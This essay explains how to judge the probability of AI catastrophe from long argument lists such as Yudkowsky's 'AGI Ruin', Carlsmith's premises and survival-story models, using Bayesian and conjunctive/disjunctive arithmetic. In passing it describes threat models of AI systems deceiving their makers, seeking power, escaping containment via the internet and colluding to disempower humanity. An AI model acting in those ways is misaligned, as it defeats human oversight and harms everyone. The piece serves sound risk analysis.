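# How much to believe a long list of arguments for AI catastrophe when you have checked only some of them

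## The reader's problem and the ideas needed to state it

People who expect advanced AI to lead to catastrophe often present their case as a long list of separate arguments. The best-known list is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had by then worked on the problem for about two decades. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. The list has 43 numbered points, and its conclusion is that AGI will kill everyone if people build it in anything like the current way.

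The conclusion matters enormously if it is true, but a reader who takes the list seriously has the time and knowledge to check perhaps a handful of its points, which range over half a dozen fields. She still has to judge how likely the conclusion is. Declining to judge doesn't help much, since she will act as if the chance were high or low anyway.

### What "AGI Ruin" contains

"Alignment" usually means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, but Yudkowsky sets a much lower standard for success. He would count the problem as solved if anybody at all survived, and he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem is solvable in principle. He guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But nobody has that textbook, he argues,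 and the first really dangerous failure would also be the last, which rules out the usual method of trying, failing and fixing. So a critic who shows that alignment is possible in principle, or that perfect alignment is unnecessary, has not yet rebutted any of the arguments on his list.

The points come in three groups. Points 1 to 9 are strategic and cover how powerful AGI would be and why nobody can simply abstain from building it. Points 10 to 36 are technical and cover how training works, what it fails to control, and why looking inside an AI won't be enough. Points 37 to 43 are about people, mostly the failings of the AI safety field.

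Beyond that there isn't much order. Yudkowsky calls it "a poorly organized list of individual rants" and says he had failed several times to write a better one. One reader found it so long and disorganised that they wrote a *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, which rearranges the points under new headings. So the numbering doesn't show which points matter most or which depend on others. MIRI later published an edited version with a new introduction, which reduces the basic argument to two steps: people will probably soon build AIs far smarter than themselves, and that seems very dangerous. The list defends the second step, so a reader who verified all 43 points would still have to judge whether people are likely to build such AIs soon.

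Three of the points show how varied the checking would be.

In point 2, Yudkowsky holds that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a moderate channel to the outside world would have little trouble gaining overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. In his example, an AI gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and pays or persuades an unwitting person to mix the results in a beaker, which produces the first stage of a factory for molecular machines. To check this, a reader needs to know biochemistry and some physics, and to judge how far intelligence alone can replace laboratory work.

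Point 4 is about politics. Yudkowsky argues that the world can't just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs (the chips that AI runs on) are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving and spreading. He says that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be too. In his view, restraint among the powerful only delays the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. The biochemist's expertise doesn't help here, because checking this point requires knowledge of chip supply chains and of how states have kept or broken past agreements.

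Point 16 is about training, in which developers repeatedly adjust an AI to reduce a numerical penalty called a loss function. Yudkowsky claims that even very thorough training on an exact loss function does not produce an AI that keeps pursuing that function in unfamiliar circumstances. His evidence is that natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet their descendants invented contraception. To check the claim, a reader needs to know machine learning and then judge whether evolution is a fair comparison, which specialists disagree about. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts something close to Yudkowsky's claim but calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy, because people can shape an AI's training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding would be a better analogy and that it suggests a much more tentative conclusion.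 Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, so an outsider will not quickly settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

In point 41, Yudkowsky says that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, though the mistakes need not all be in the hopeful direction. A careful checker should therefore expect to find errors, and finding one does not refute the list.

### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

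Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Odds express the same information as the ratio of the credence in a claim to the credence in its denial, so a credence of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1:4. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts odds back to a credence.

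Odds are convenient because they make it easy to take account of new evidence. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) gives a simple example. One patient in five has a disease, so the odds that a patient is sick are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying 1:4 by 3 gives new odds of 3:4, which is a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43.

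Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick, and 18 of them test positive. The other 80 are healthy, and 24 of them test positive. So 18 of the 42 positive results come from sick people.

The patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick, even though the test catches 90% of cases. People who look only at the 90% get this wrong, and readers of arguments can make the same mistake by considering only how strongly they would expect a worrying fact about AI if we were heading for disaster. They also need to consider how strongly they would expect the same fact if we were not.

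The University of Dundee's *Updating odds* points out that if evidence is equally probable whether a claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Such evidence may be genuine, but it has no bearing on the claim.

Two points are independent if learning whether one is true would leave your credence in the other unchanged. An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion needs all of several claims to be true, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. A list gives little sign of whether its points are independent, or whether they form a conjunctive or disjunctive argument. The research group AI Impacts warns in a footnote to *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) that its ten arguments often don't use independent evidence or point to independent scenarios, and that some describe the same route to the same catastrophe using different concepts. Ten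 such arguments may together provide rather less than ten times the support of one.

### Whether a point is true, and how far it supports the conclusion

"Is this point right?" combines two questions, whether the statement is true and how much it implies for the risk, but readers usually answer it as one. In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at the AI company DeepMind rated their agreement with each point on the list. They often agreed with a point as stated but disagreed about how much it implied, and many of these cases got unclear, middling ratings. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* concludes that they should have collected two scores, one for the statement and one for its implications.

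Point 3 shows how a claim can be true without being evidence of catastrophe. In it, Yudkowsky says that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone. One of the DeepMind researchers said that if "dangerous" just means that failure implies extinction, the point is a truism. A truism is true whether or not catastrophe is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The point would be frightening if it made the stronger claim that nobody can learn anything useful about alignment before that try. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the two claims. Christiano accepts the first but rejects the second, because he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems.

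In point 13, a subtler case, Yudkowsky argues that many alignment problems won't show up until AI is already dangerous. One of his reasons is deception: an AI that has learned to look well-behaved to fool its makers would hide whatever else is wrong with it. Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance. He also makes a separate objection, which would stand even if they had to face deception first. If they fail to solve deception, everybody dies whatever it was hiding, and if they succeed, they can go on to study the other problems. Either way, the hidden problems barely change the overall chance of success. This seems right, though it assumes there is time left to work on the rest.

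A point can also be wrong as written even though most of the support for it holds. In point 6, Yudkowsky says that somebody must use AGI for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that stops everyone else from building a lethal one. The DeepMind team listed this among the points they disagreed with most. They accepted that something has to end the period of acute danger, but didn't think it had to be one sudden move by a small group. A reader who just marks point 6 "false" therefore also rejects the part that the critics agree with.

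Suppose a reader starts at even odds on catastrophe, chosen only to keep the sums easy. She thinks a certain point has a 90% chance of being true if catastrophe is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't, so her credence in the point is 0.75. If she checks it and it holds, the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, and her credence in catastrophe rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If it fails, the ratio is 10/40, or 0.25, and her credence drops to 0.2. She thinks a second point is 75% likely to be true whether or not catastrophe is coming. She finds it as believable as the first, but checking it can't change her credence in catastrophe.

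A point like the first is load-bearing, meaning that its failure would substantially change the credence in the conclusion. Success raised her credence by only 0.1, while failure would have cut it by 0.3, because she already expected the point to hold.

Support also comes in degrees, and much of the disagreement among experts is about the degree. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that plenty of arguments suggest AI systems could end up with catastrophically wrong goals. He thinks they make this outcome plausible and justify a lot of work to prevent it, but he finds none of them particularly compelling as an argument that it would happen by default. Shah can accept many points as true and still reach a very different conclusion from Yudkowsky's.

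### A list of forty points

A made-up list is easier to work with than a real one. This one has 40 points in support of the conclusion that AI will cause a catastrophe. Four of them are load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion depends on them. The other 36 give examples, answer objections, or approach one of the four from another angle. A reader has time to check eight points, two of which happen to be load-bearing. She checks them properly and finds that six hold and two do not.

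Six of the eight points she checked were right, which at best lets her estimate that 75% of the 40 points are true. She shouldn't therefore be 75% confident of catastrophe, because the share of true points doesn't show what those points support. Two errors in eight also aren't enough reason to dismiss the writer, because the list could lose a good number of its 36 lesser points without much damage to the conclusion.

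It matters which two points failed. The argument may be nearly as strong as before if both were incidental examples, but it may be seriously weakened if it depended on one of them. She also hasn't checked the other 32 points, which include two of the four that matter most to the argument. The same author wrote those, presumably with about as much care, so her results for the eight she checked should be some evidence about the rest.

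What credence should she now have in the conclusion?

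## Working out how the points depend on one another

The reader who has checked eight of the 40 points can't tell how much to believe the whole list until she knows how the points depend on one another. She can find out by turning the list into a tree of claims.

### Turning a list into a tree

A tree of claims has the conclusion at the top, the claims that directly support it underneath, and the reasons for each of those claims further down. To build one, she first writes out the exact conclusion, including what counts as a catastrophe and by what date. Then, for each point, she supposes it is false while everything else on the list is true. If the conclusion no longer follows, the point belongs in the top row, and she joins it to its neighbours with "and". If the conclusion still follows, she finds the claim the point was supporting and puts the point under it. Where several points would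 each be enough to establish the same claim, she joins them with "or".

Authors leave out what seems obvious to them, so she should also ask whether the top row implies the conclusion, and add whatever is missing.

In the tree for the made-up list, the four load-bearing points are in the top row and the other 36 are below them. If one of those 36 is wrong, it matters a good deal if it was the only reason given for a load-bearing point, but very little if it was one of nine reasons.

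Real trees usually mix the two kinds of join. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the pattern "A and B, or C". MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) has an "or" inside an "and". Its case for ruin needs the claim that an AGI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans at them, but any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough to make that claim true. A critic who shows that such an AI would be no faster than people has ruled out only one of these advantages.

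### The arithmetic of "and" and "or"

Write P(A) for the credence in A, and P(B | A) for the credence in B on the supposition that A is true. The chain rule gives the credence that several claims are all true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

A reader may think it unlikely that AI systems will ever escape human control, but much more likely if she supposes that companies have already released powerful systems they don't know how to align. Multiplying the probabilities of the points together requires the second estimate.

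For "at least one of these", it is easiest to work out the chance that none is true and subtract it from 1:

P(A or B or C) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B | not A) × P(not C | not A and not B)

If the claims are independent, supposing that one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, so a reader can use the plain probabilities. Suppose she gives each of three independent claims a credence of 0.2. If catastrophe follows only when all three are true, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. If it follows when at least one is true, the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.488.

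De Morgan's law connects the two formulas. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B", and "not (A or B)" means the same as "not A, and not B". If a catastrophe needs A, B and C to be true, then we avoid it if any one of them is false. Every conjunctive case for catastrophe is therefore also a disjunctive case for safety, and vice versa. So pointing out that a scenario "needs six things to happen" settles little unless we also estimate how probable those things are. A pessimist can reply that survival needs ten things to happen, and both may be right.

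### The escapes that "AGI Ruin" tries to close

Yudkowsky introduces his points as truths that contradict various false beliefs about why people would survive AGI. Many of them make most sense as attempts to close off one escape:

- nobody builds AGI (point 4)
- people build only weak, safe systems, or use a weak system to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one (points 5 to 7)
- developers give AGI exactly the values we would want, or else make it accept correction even though its goals differ from ours (point 24)
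- people check the AI's plans before it carries them out (point 30)
- several AIs hold one another in check (points 34 and 35)
- operators keep the AI sealed off from the world (point 36)

The conclusion that everybody dies requires every plan for preventing it to fail. A list like this can obscure that, because it reads as a series of separate ways to die, any one of which would be enough. If the world could stop building AGI, for example, every technical point on the list could be true and people would still be alive. One fatal defect is enough to make a particular plan fail, so the argument needs, roughly, at least one such defect in every plan.

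How much damage an error does therefore depends on where it falls in the argument. For example, developers might hope to train an AI on human feedback until it behaves well. Three of the points are objections to this. Point 10 is that training in safe conditions would have to carry over to dangerous ones. Point 16 is that an AI does not end up pursuing the thing it was trained on. Point 20 is that human raters make systematic errors, which the AI would learn too. Yudkowsky thinks points 10 and 16 are each enough to defeat many naive proposals. Suppose the three objections are independent, each has a 50% chance of being right, and any one of them would rule out the approach. The approach could then work only if all three are wrong, which has a 12.5% chance. Refuting one objection doubles that chance to 25%, so the approach would still probably fail.

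Points that look separate can also rest on the same claim. In points 7, 11 and 30, Yudkowsky relies on the claim that no action is both weak enough for an AI to perform safely and strong enough to stop everybody else from building a lethal AGI. If someone found such an action, all three points would be in doubt. They would also matter much less if point 6 were wrong and no single drastic step were necessary, as the DeepMind team thought. A reader with time for only a few checks would learn more from checking point 6 than from checking any of the points that depend on it.

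### Carlsmith's six premises

Some authors build the tree themselves. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which gives six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion.

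| By 2070: | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
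| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. He was unsure of this figure. His low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to over 10%.

He worried that the way he had divided up the argument might itself distort the answer, for example through the multiple-stage fallacy, so he wrote it out in other forms. One has only three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and gives 4.6%. He then turned the same three around into reasons for expecting to be fine. The chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070 is 35%. If they can, there is a 65% chance that safe ones aren't much harder to build. If safe ones are much harder, there is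 still an 80% chance that the unsafe ones don't disempower humanity. The chance of avoiding this catastrophe is:

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.9545

This leaves 4.6% for catastrophe, as De Morgan's law requires. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Someone who isn't used to them might get more out of the exercise. If their probabilities for the two versions don't add up to 100%, at least one of them is wrong.

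### Soares's case that ruin is disjunctive

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022), then MIRI's executive director, argues that survival is a small target that humanity would have to hit. He was replying to people who had misunderstood his pessimism to mean that catastrophe was the small target. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

He groups the things that need to go right under three headings, and expects ruin if any of them goes wrong. First, the world has to allow somebody to use AI to make things good, which requires that a workable strategy exists, that a leading organisation accepts it and has enough time, and that governments don't wreck it. Second, researchers have to solve the technical problem, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Third, the first organisation to build AGI has to be able to tell a real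 solution from a fake one, notice warning signs, and keep its technology from leaking.

Suppose each of the three headings has a 40% chance of going right, given that the ones before it did. The chance of survival is then 6.4%, and the chance of ruin is 93.6%. Soares does not do this multiplication, and he admits that it would mislead. A civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He is pessimistic mostly because he thinks humanity isn't that competent, and he cites the American government's handling of COVID-19. He also accepts that some requirements can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation.

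A commenter on the post, titotal, pointed out that Soares assumes an early AGI that turned against us would win, but doesn't list this among the things that have to be true. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied with reasons to believe it, chiefly that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. Whether or not the premise is true, it belongs in the top row of the tree, because if it is false, humanity can fail at everything on Soares's list and still survive.

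Carlsmith lists what must happen for disaster and puts its probability at 5%, while Soares lists what must happen for survival and puts the probability of disaster at over 90%. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and whether people would notice failures and correct them in time. Carlsmith thinks they well might, while Soares calls it wishful thinking to hope that a warning would make people take the danger seriously. Different views about when AI will arrive explain little of the gap, because even if we assume that Carlsmith's first two premises are true, the other four still give only about 10%. The difference in form can't explain it either, because by De Morgan's law a list of requirements for disaster can be rewritten as a list of ways to survive. A reader choosing between them can therefore focus on alignment and correction, and ignore the argument about which of them has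 the conjunctive case.

### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) try to list the ways humanity might survive. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of their four survival stories, one of the premises is false.

In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI. The authors' main objection is that progress has been fast and attracts a great deal of money and talent. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research, perhaps after a bad accident. But developers are in a race, and the ban would have to hold for thousands of years, the period they have in mind.

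In the alignment story, powerful AI arrives but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. Indifference would be enough. But even an indifferent AI might compete with people for resources, and if it left us alone, companies would go back to work on one that was more useful to them. In the oversight story, some AIs do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. The objection to this story is that every safety method has weak spots, such as a tired human supervisor, and that small risks add up over thousands of years.

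They compare the situation to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. If the first lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, we toss the second, and so on, and four tails mean destruction. So each story needs a probability that supposes the previous ones have failed, and the risk is the product of the four chances of failure. They work this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
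|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and ends up with a risk 6,561 times smaller. Moderate disagreements about each story can therefore produce an enormous disagreement about the risk.

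Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, and that anybody who puts it lower has to be very confident in particular survival stories. But moderate confidence in each story is enough. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance between them must give alignment and oversight at least 75% between them to get the risk down to 5%. If two stories each have a 50% chance, the chance that at least one comes true is already 75%, and at 55% each it is about 80%. Somebody who gave all four stories 60% would put the risk at 2.6%. The argument for 5% depends on the objections to each story being strong enough to keep its probability down to about 50%.

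### Upper and lower bounds

Carlsmith, like Cappelen and colleagues, multiplies the probabilities of a series of things that must all go wrong. But the two methods err in opposite directions, as Leonard Dung explains in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to Cappelen and colleagues' survival-stories paper.

A list of survival stories may be incomplete. If humanity could also survive in some way that nobody has thought of, then all four stories could fail without a catastrophe, and the calculated risk is too high. An argument like Carlsmith's has the opposite weakness. His premises are together enough for catastrophe, but catastrophe could also come about when some of them are false, so the calculated risk is too low. Carlsmith himself calls his estimate a lower bound, because somebody might, for example, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without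 any strong incentive. In symbols:

P(all the premises are true) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ P(all the listed survival stories fail)

Dung recommends doing both calculations. If a reader estimates the risk at 8% from routes to destruction and 20% from survival stories, she can place it between the two. If she gets 30% from the routes and 15% from the stories, she has contradicted herself and needs to find out where.

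She can't simply take the two numbers from different authors, though, because the bounds hold only if both numbers use the same definition of catastrophe and cover the same period. Carlsmith counts any permanent loss of power by nearly all of humanity as a catastrophe, but only up to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead, and they count a world governed by AIs as survival if people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives. The bounds also hold only if the probabilities used to calculate them are sound.

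Dung's example of a neglected story is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all hostile to human interests, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. In their published response, Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story and agreed that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. As an analogy, if you list the reasons a friend might skip your party, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels, you may miss one, but it would be odd if your friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list.

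The analogy is weaker than they suggest. We know why people skip parties because we have seen them do it many times, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI. Dung also found a missing story almost at once. Its effect on the risk depends on how probable it is if the other four fail. A probability of 20% cuts the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%, and a probability of 50% cuts it to 3.1%. Yudkowsky would put the probability close to zero, since he argues in point 34 that such AIs would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

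### One project and many projects

The same danger can be conjunctive for one AI project, because several conditions must all hold, and disjunctive across projects, because any one of them could cause a catastrophe. For a single project to do so, its AI must have goals that give it a reason to take over, its makers must fail to correct those goals, the AI must gain access to the outside world, and it must be powerful enough to succeed. If each condition has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the risk from the project is 6.25%. But more projects will follow. If ten projects each carry that risk, given that the earlier ones went well, the total risk is 1 − 0.9375¹⁰, or about 48%.

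This is one way a person can expect the first powerful AI to turn out fine and still be very worried. It also helps explain why Yudkowsky puts so much weight on stopping everyone else, and why Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could last.

The total risk depends heavily on whether the risk per project falls as people gain experience. If it starts at 6.25% and halves with each project, the total never exceeds about 12%, however many projects there are. But later developers may be less careful. An estimate may cover the first such system, all systems before some date, or all systems ever, so a reader should find out which before using it.

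### What one refuted point does

Suppose a reader begins as the moderate optimist, with four survival stories at 50% each, and then learns something that raises one of them to 90%. That story's chance of failure drops from 50% to 10%, so the risk drops from 6.25% to 1.25%. The risk is the product of the four chances of failure, so cutting any one of them to a fifth cuts the risk to a fifth.

Now suppose instead that she believes there are four independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance. The risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If she learns that one route is impossible, the risk falls by only about a fifth, to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

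One good rebuttal may justify a large change of mind or a small one, and a reader can't tell which without a tree of how the points depend on one another. A critic who refutes one of several routes to catastrophe is wrong to say the whole case has collapsed. But a defender would also be wrong to answer that there are plenty of other arguments if the refuted point was the only one ruling out a particular way of avoiding catastrophe.

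Readers can also easily overestimate how much a rebuttal raises the probability of a survival story. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that powerful AIs would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since countries also have conflicting goals and mostly don't destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another because their powers are comparable, and that superintelligent AIs might have nothing to fear from us. They add that they never claimed to have proved that alignment will fail, and that the disputed consideration only had to lower its chances of success by a few percentage points. A reader who sides with Svarc on this point might reasonably raise alignment from 50% to 60%, which lowers the risk from 6.25% to 5%. To lower it to 1.25%, she would need a positive reason to expect alignment to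 succeed, not just a weakness in one argument against it.

A precaution that makes one route to disaster less likely may make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most powerful models to governments and trusted parties, which would reduce some dangers but could also concentrate power. A reader who rules out a route because she expects people to take some precaution should therefore ask how that precaution affects the other routes. She needn't do this if she rules out the route because it is physically impossible.

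### The risk that remains if the argument fails

Refuting an argument for a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is false. If "the argument holds" means that all its premises are true, and the premises really do imply catastrophe, then:

P(catastrophe) = P(argument holds) + P(argument fails) × P(catastrophe | argument fails)

When a reader becomes certain that the argument fails, the first term becomes zero but the last factor remains, so her credence falls to what she thinks the risk would be without the argument.

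Carlsmith's report allows a rough estimate of this remaining risk. He says he would add a percentage point or two to his 5% for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit all six premises. Since he puts the chance that at least one premise is false at 95%, the risk in that case is about 1% to 2%. This is consistent with his saying that he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that a premise was false. The remaining risk would depend on which premise was false. It would be lower if nobody could build the kind of AI he describes by 2070 than if people could build it but had no strong incentive to.

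That figure covers only AI that seeks power for itself. Carlsmith sets aside cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people or goes wrong in some other way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe several such routes. People could do severe harm with systems that have little independence. Competing companies could release unsafe products. Institutions could hand over decisions bit by bit until people had no realistic way to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to put a probability on any of this, so their analysis gives a reason to think the risk from these other routes is above zero, but no estimate of its size.

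The reader with the 40 points is in the same position. If all four load-bearing points were false, she would still need a credence that AI causes a catastrophe in some way the list doesn't cover. She would have to get that number from outside the list.

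## Common errors in multiplying or adding many probabilities

Once a reader has a tree of claims, she can assign a probability to each claim and calculate the total. The formulas for "and" and "or" are theorems, so any error must come from the numbers or the tree. Small errors in many numbers can make the total badly wrong.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, from the crowded early months to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

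Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's nomination alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* instead criticizes what Silver's figures implied about the last two stages. When Yudkowsky wrote it, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied only 25%.

Yudkowsky thinks multiplying the probabilities of many stages gives too low a result mainly because people don't condition enough on the earlier stages. Silver needed to estimate how Trump would do late in the race, assuming he had already survived months of scrutiny and won early states. Morris (2016) recounts that Silver's team had compared Trump to weak earlier candidates such as Herman Cain. If Trump got that far, the comparison was probably wrong and his later chances were much better. Even people who know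 they should condition on earlier stages find it hard to imagine being that surprised, so they revise their estimates too little.

People also avoid extreme probabilities. The market's 74% implied something like 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident beforehand. Someone who never goes above 80% for any stage can't get above 11% for a ten-stage event, however likely the event really is, so a motivated sceptic can get a low answer just by adding stages. Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people forget alternative routes, so some of the "required" stages aren't required, though he doesn't think this did much harm in Silver's case.

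The last two stages explain only part of Silver's low figure. Replacing them with the market's 74% and leaving the other four at 50% still gives only 4.6%. According to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver later concluded that he should have started at 10% to 12%, and admitted that he had "acted like a pundit" instead of building a proper statistical model. Six stages at 70% each would have given 12%, more than seven times the result at 50% each, yet few people could say with confidence whether a stage like "survives heightened scrutiny" deserves 50% or 70%.

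### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone will be able to revive people who were frozen when they died. Kaufman had listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each one.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that he did use conditional probabilities. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He saw no alternative route worth including, since he put the chance of reviving the body itself, instead of scanning the brain and running it on a computer, at less than 0.1%. He admits that his first version gave far too much weight to "other" reasons for failure, 75% in total, but he had since corrected this. He also denies being a motivated sceptic, because he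 had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the probability of success had come out high enough.

He concedes that it is hard to take in a series of imagined surprises. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that if a patient stays safely frozen through every danger on Kaufman's list, the best explanation may be that cryonics has become popular and well funded. That would also make it more likely that someone develops a way to revive people. Kaufman would have had to look for such explanations at each of about thirty steps.

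Kaufman also argues that the method generally works well. Businesses use it to predict what share of people will complete each step toward a purchase, and it does much better than guessing the final share directly. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time. Two failures that a critic picked out are weak evidence against a method with that record.

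Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps has worked when people had good numbers for each step, but they may not have them for AI. A business can count how many customers get from each step to the next, and nobody has counts like that for AI takeover.

### Stages that succeed or fail together

Suppose a jar contains jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and you don't know which. Someone who multiplies together a one-in-three chance of blue for each draw will conclude that drawing 100 blue beans in a row is practically impossible. The true chance is one in three. If the first bean is blue, all the others must be too, so the first factor in the chain rule is 1/3 and the other 99 are 1.

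Weaker connections between claims can also make a total badly wrong. Suppose a claim is true only if 24 smaller claims are all true, and its correct probability is 0.9. A reader who gives each smaller claim 0.95 and multiplies gets 0.95²⁴, or 0.29. To reach 0.9, she would have to give each one about 0.996, and hardly anyone would choose a number that high.

Yet her 0.95 may have been right for each of the 24 claims, and her only mistake may have been to multiply as if the claims were independent. Suppose they all depend on one underlying fact, which has a 90% chance of holding. If it holds, all 24 claims are true, and if it doesn't, each independently has a 50% chance of being true. Each claim then has a probability of 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5), or 0.95, but the probability that all 24 are true is still just over 0.9.

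Pessimists about AI can make the same mistake of treating related outcomes as independent. According to one argument for doom, perhaps two dozen things will change between the time when people can still correct an AI and the time when it is too powerful to correct. Developers may foresee most of these changes and prepare for them, the argument goes, but some of their solutions are bound to fail, and one failure is fatal. This sounds convincing because nobody would risk the world on 24 independent successes, but the successes may not be independent. Someone could once have argued in the same way that no program would ever make pictures people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. Image generators now make such pictures, and developers did not have to solve each problem separately.

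The comparison is weak because developers didn't get image generators right the first time. They improved them over many attempts, which they could do because a bad picture does little harm. So image generators show that many successes can have a common cause, but they are poor evidence that AI developers would succeed if they had only one try. A reader should ask whether a single factor, such as the reliability of training in new situations, would settle most of the 24 changes at once. If so, her credence about that factor matters much more than the number of changes.

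Carlsmith made each of his six probabilities conditional on the earlier premises, as the multiplication rule requires. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that even people who do this underestimate how closely the stages are connected. The post calculates the correlations between the estimates that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for each stage. They were mostly positive, so a reviewer who gave a high number for one stage tended to give high numbers for others. The post attributes this to general habits of thought that affect several answers at once. For instance, someone who expects sudden jumps in technology is more likely to think both that alignment is hard and that a misaligned AI could take over.

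The author also says that readers should put almost no trust in this test. The correlations are not independent, which undermines the calculation of statistical significance, and the author left out one reviewer and had to adapt the answers of Soares, who had used different stages. Correlations between reviewers also don't show that any one of them conditioned too little.

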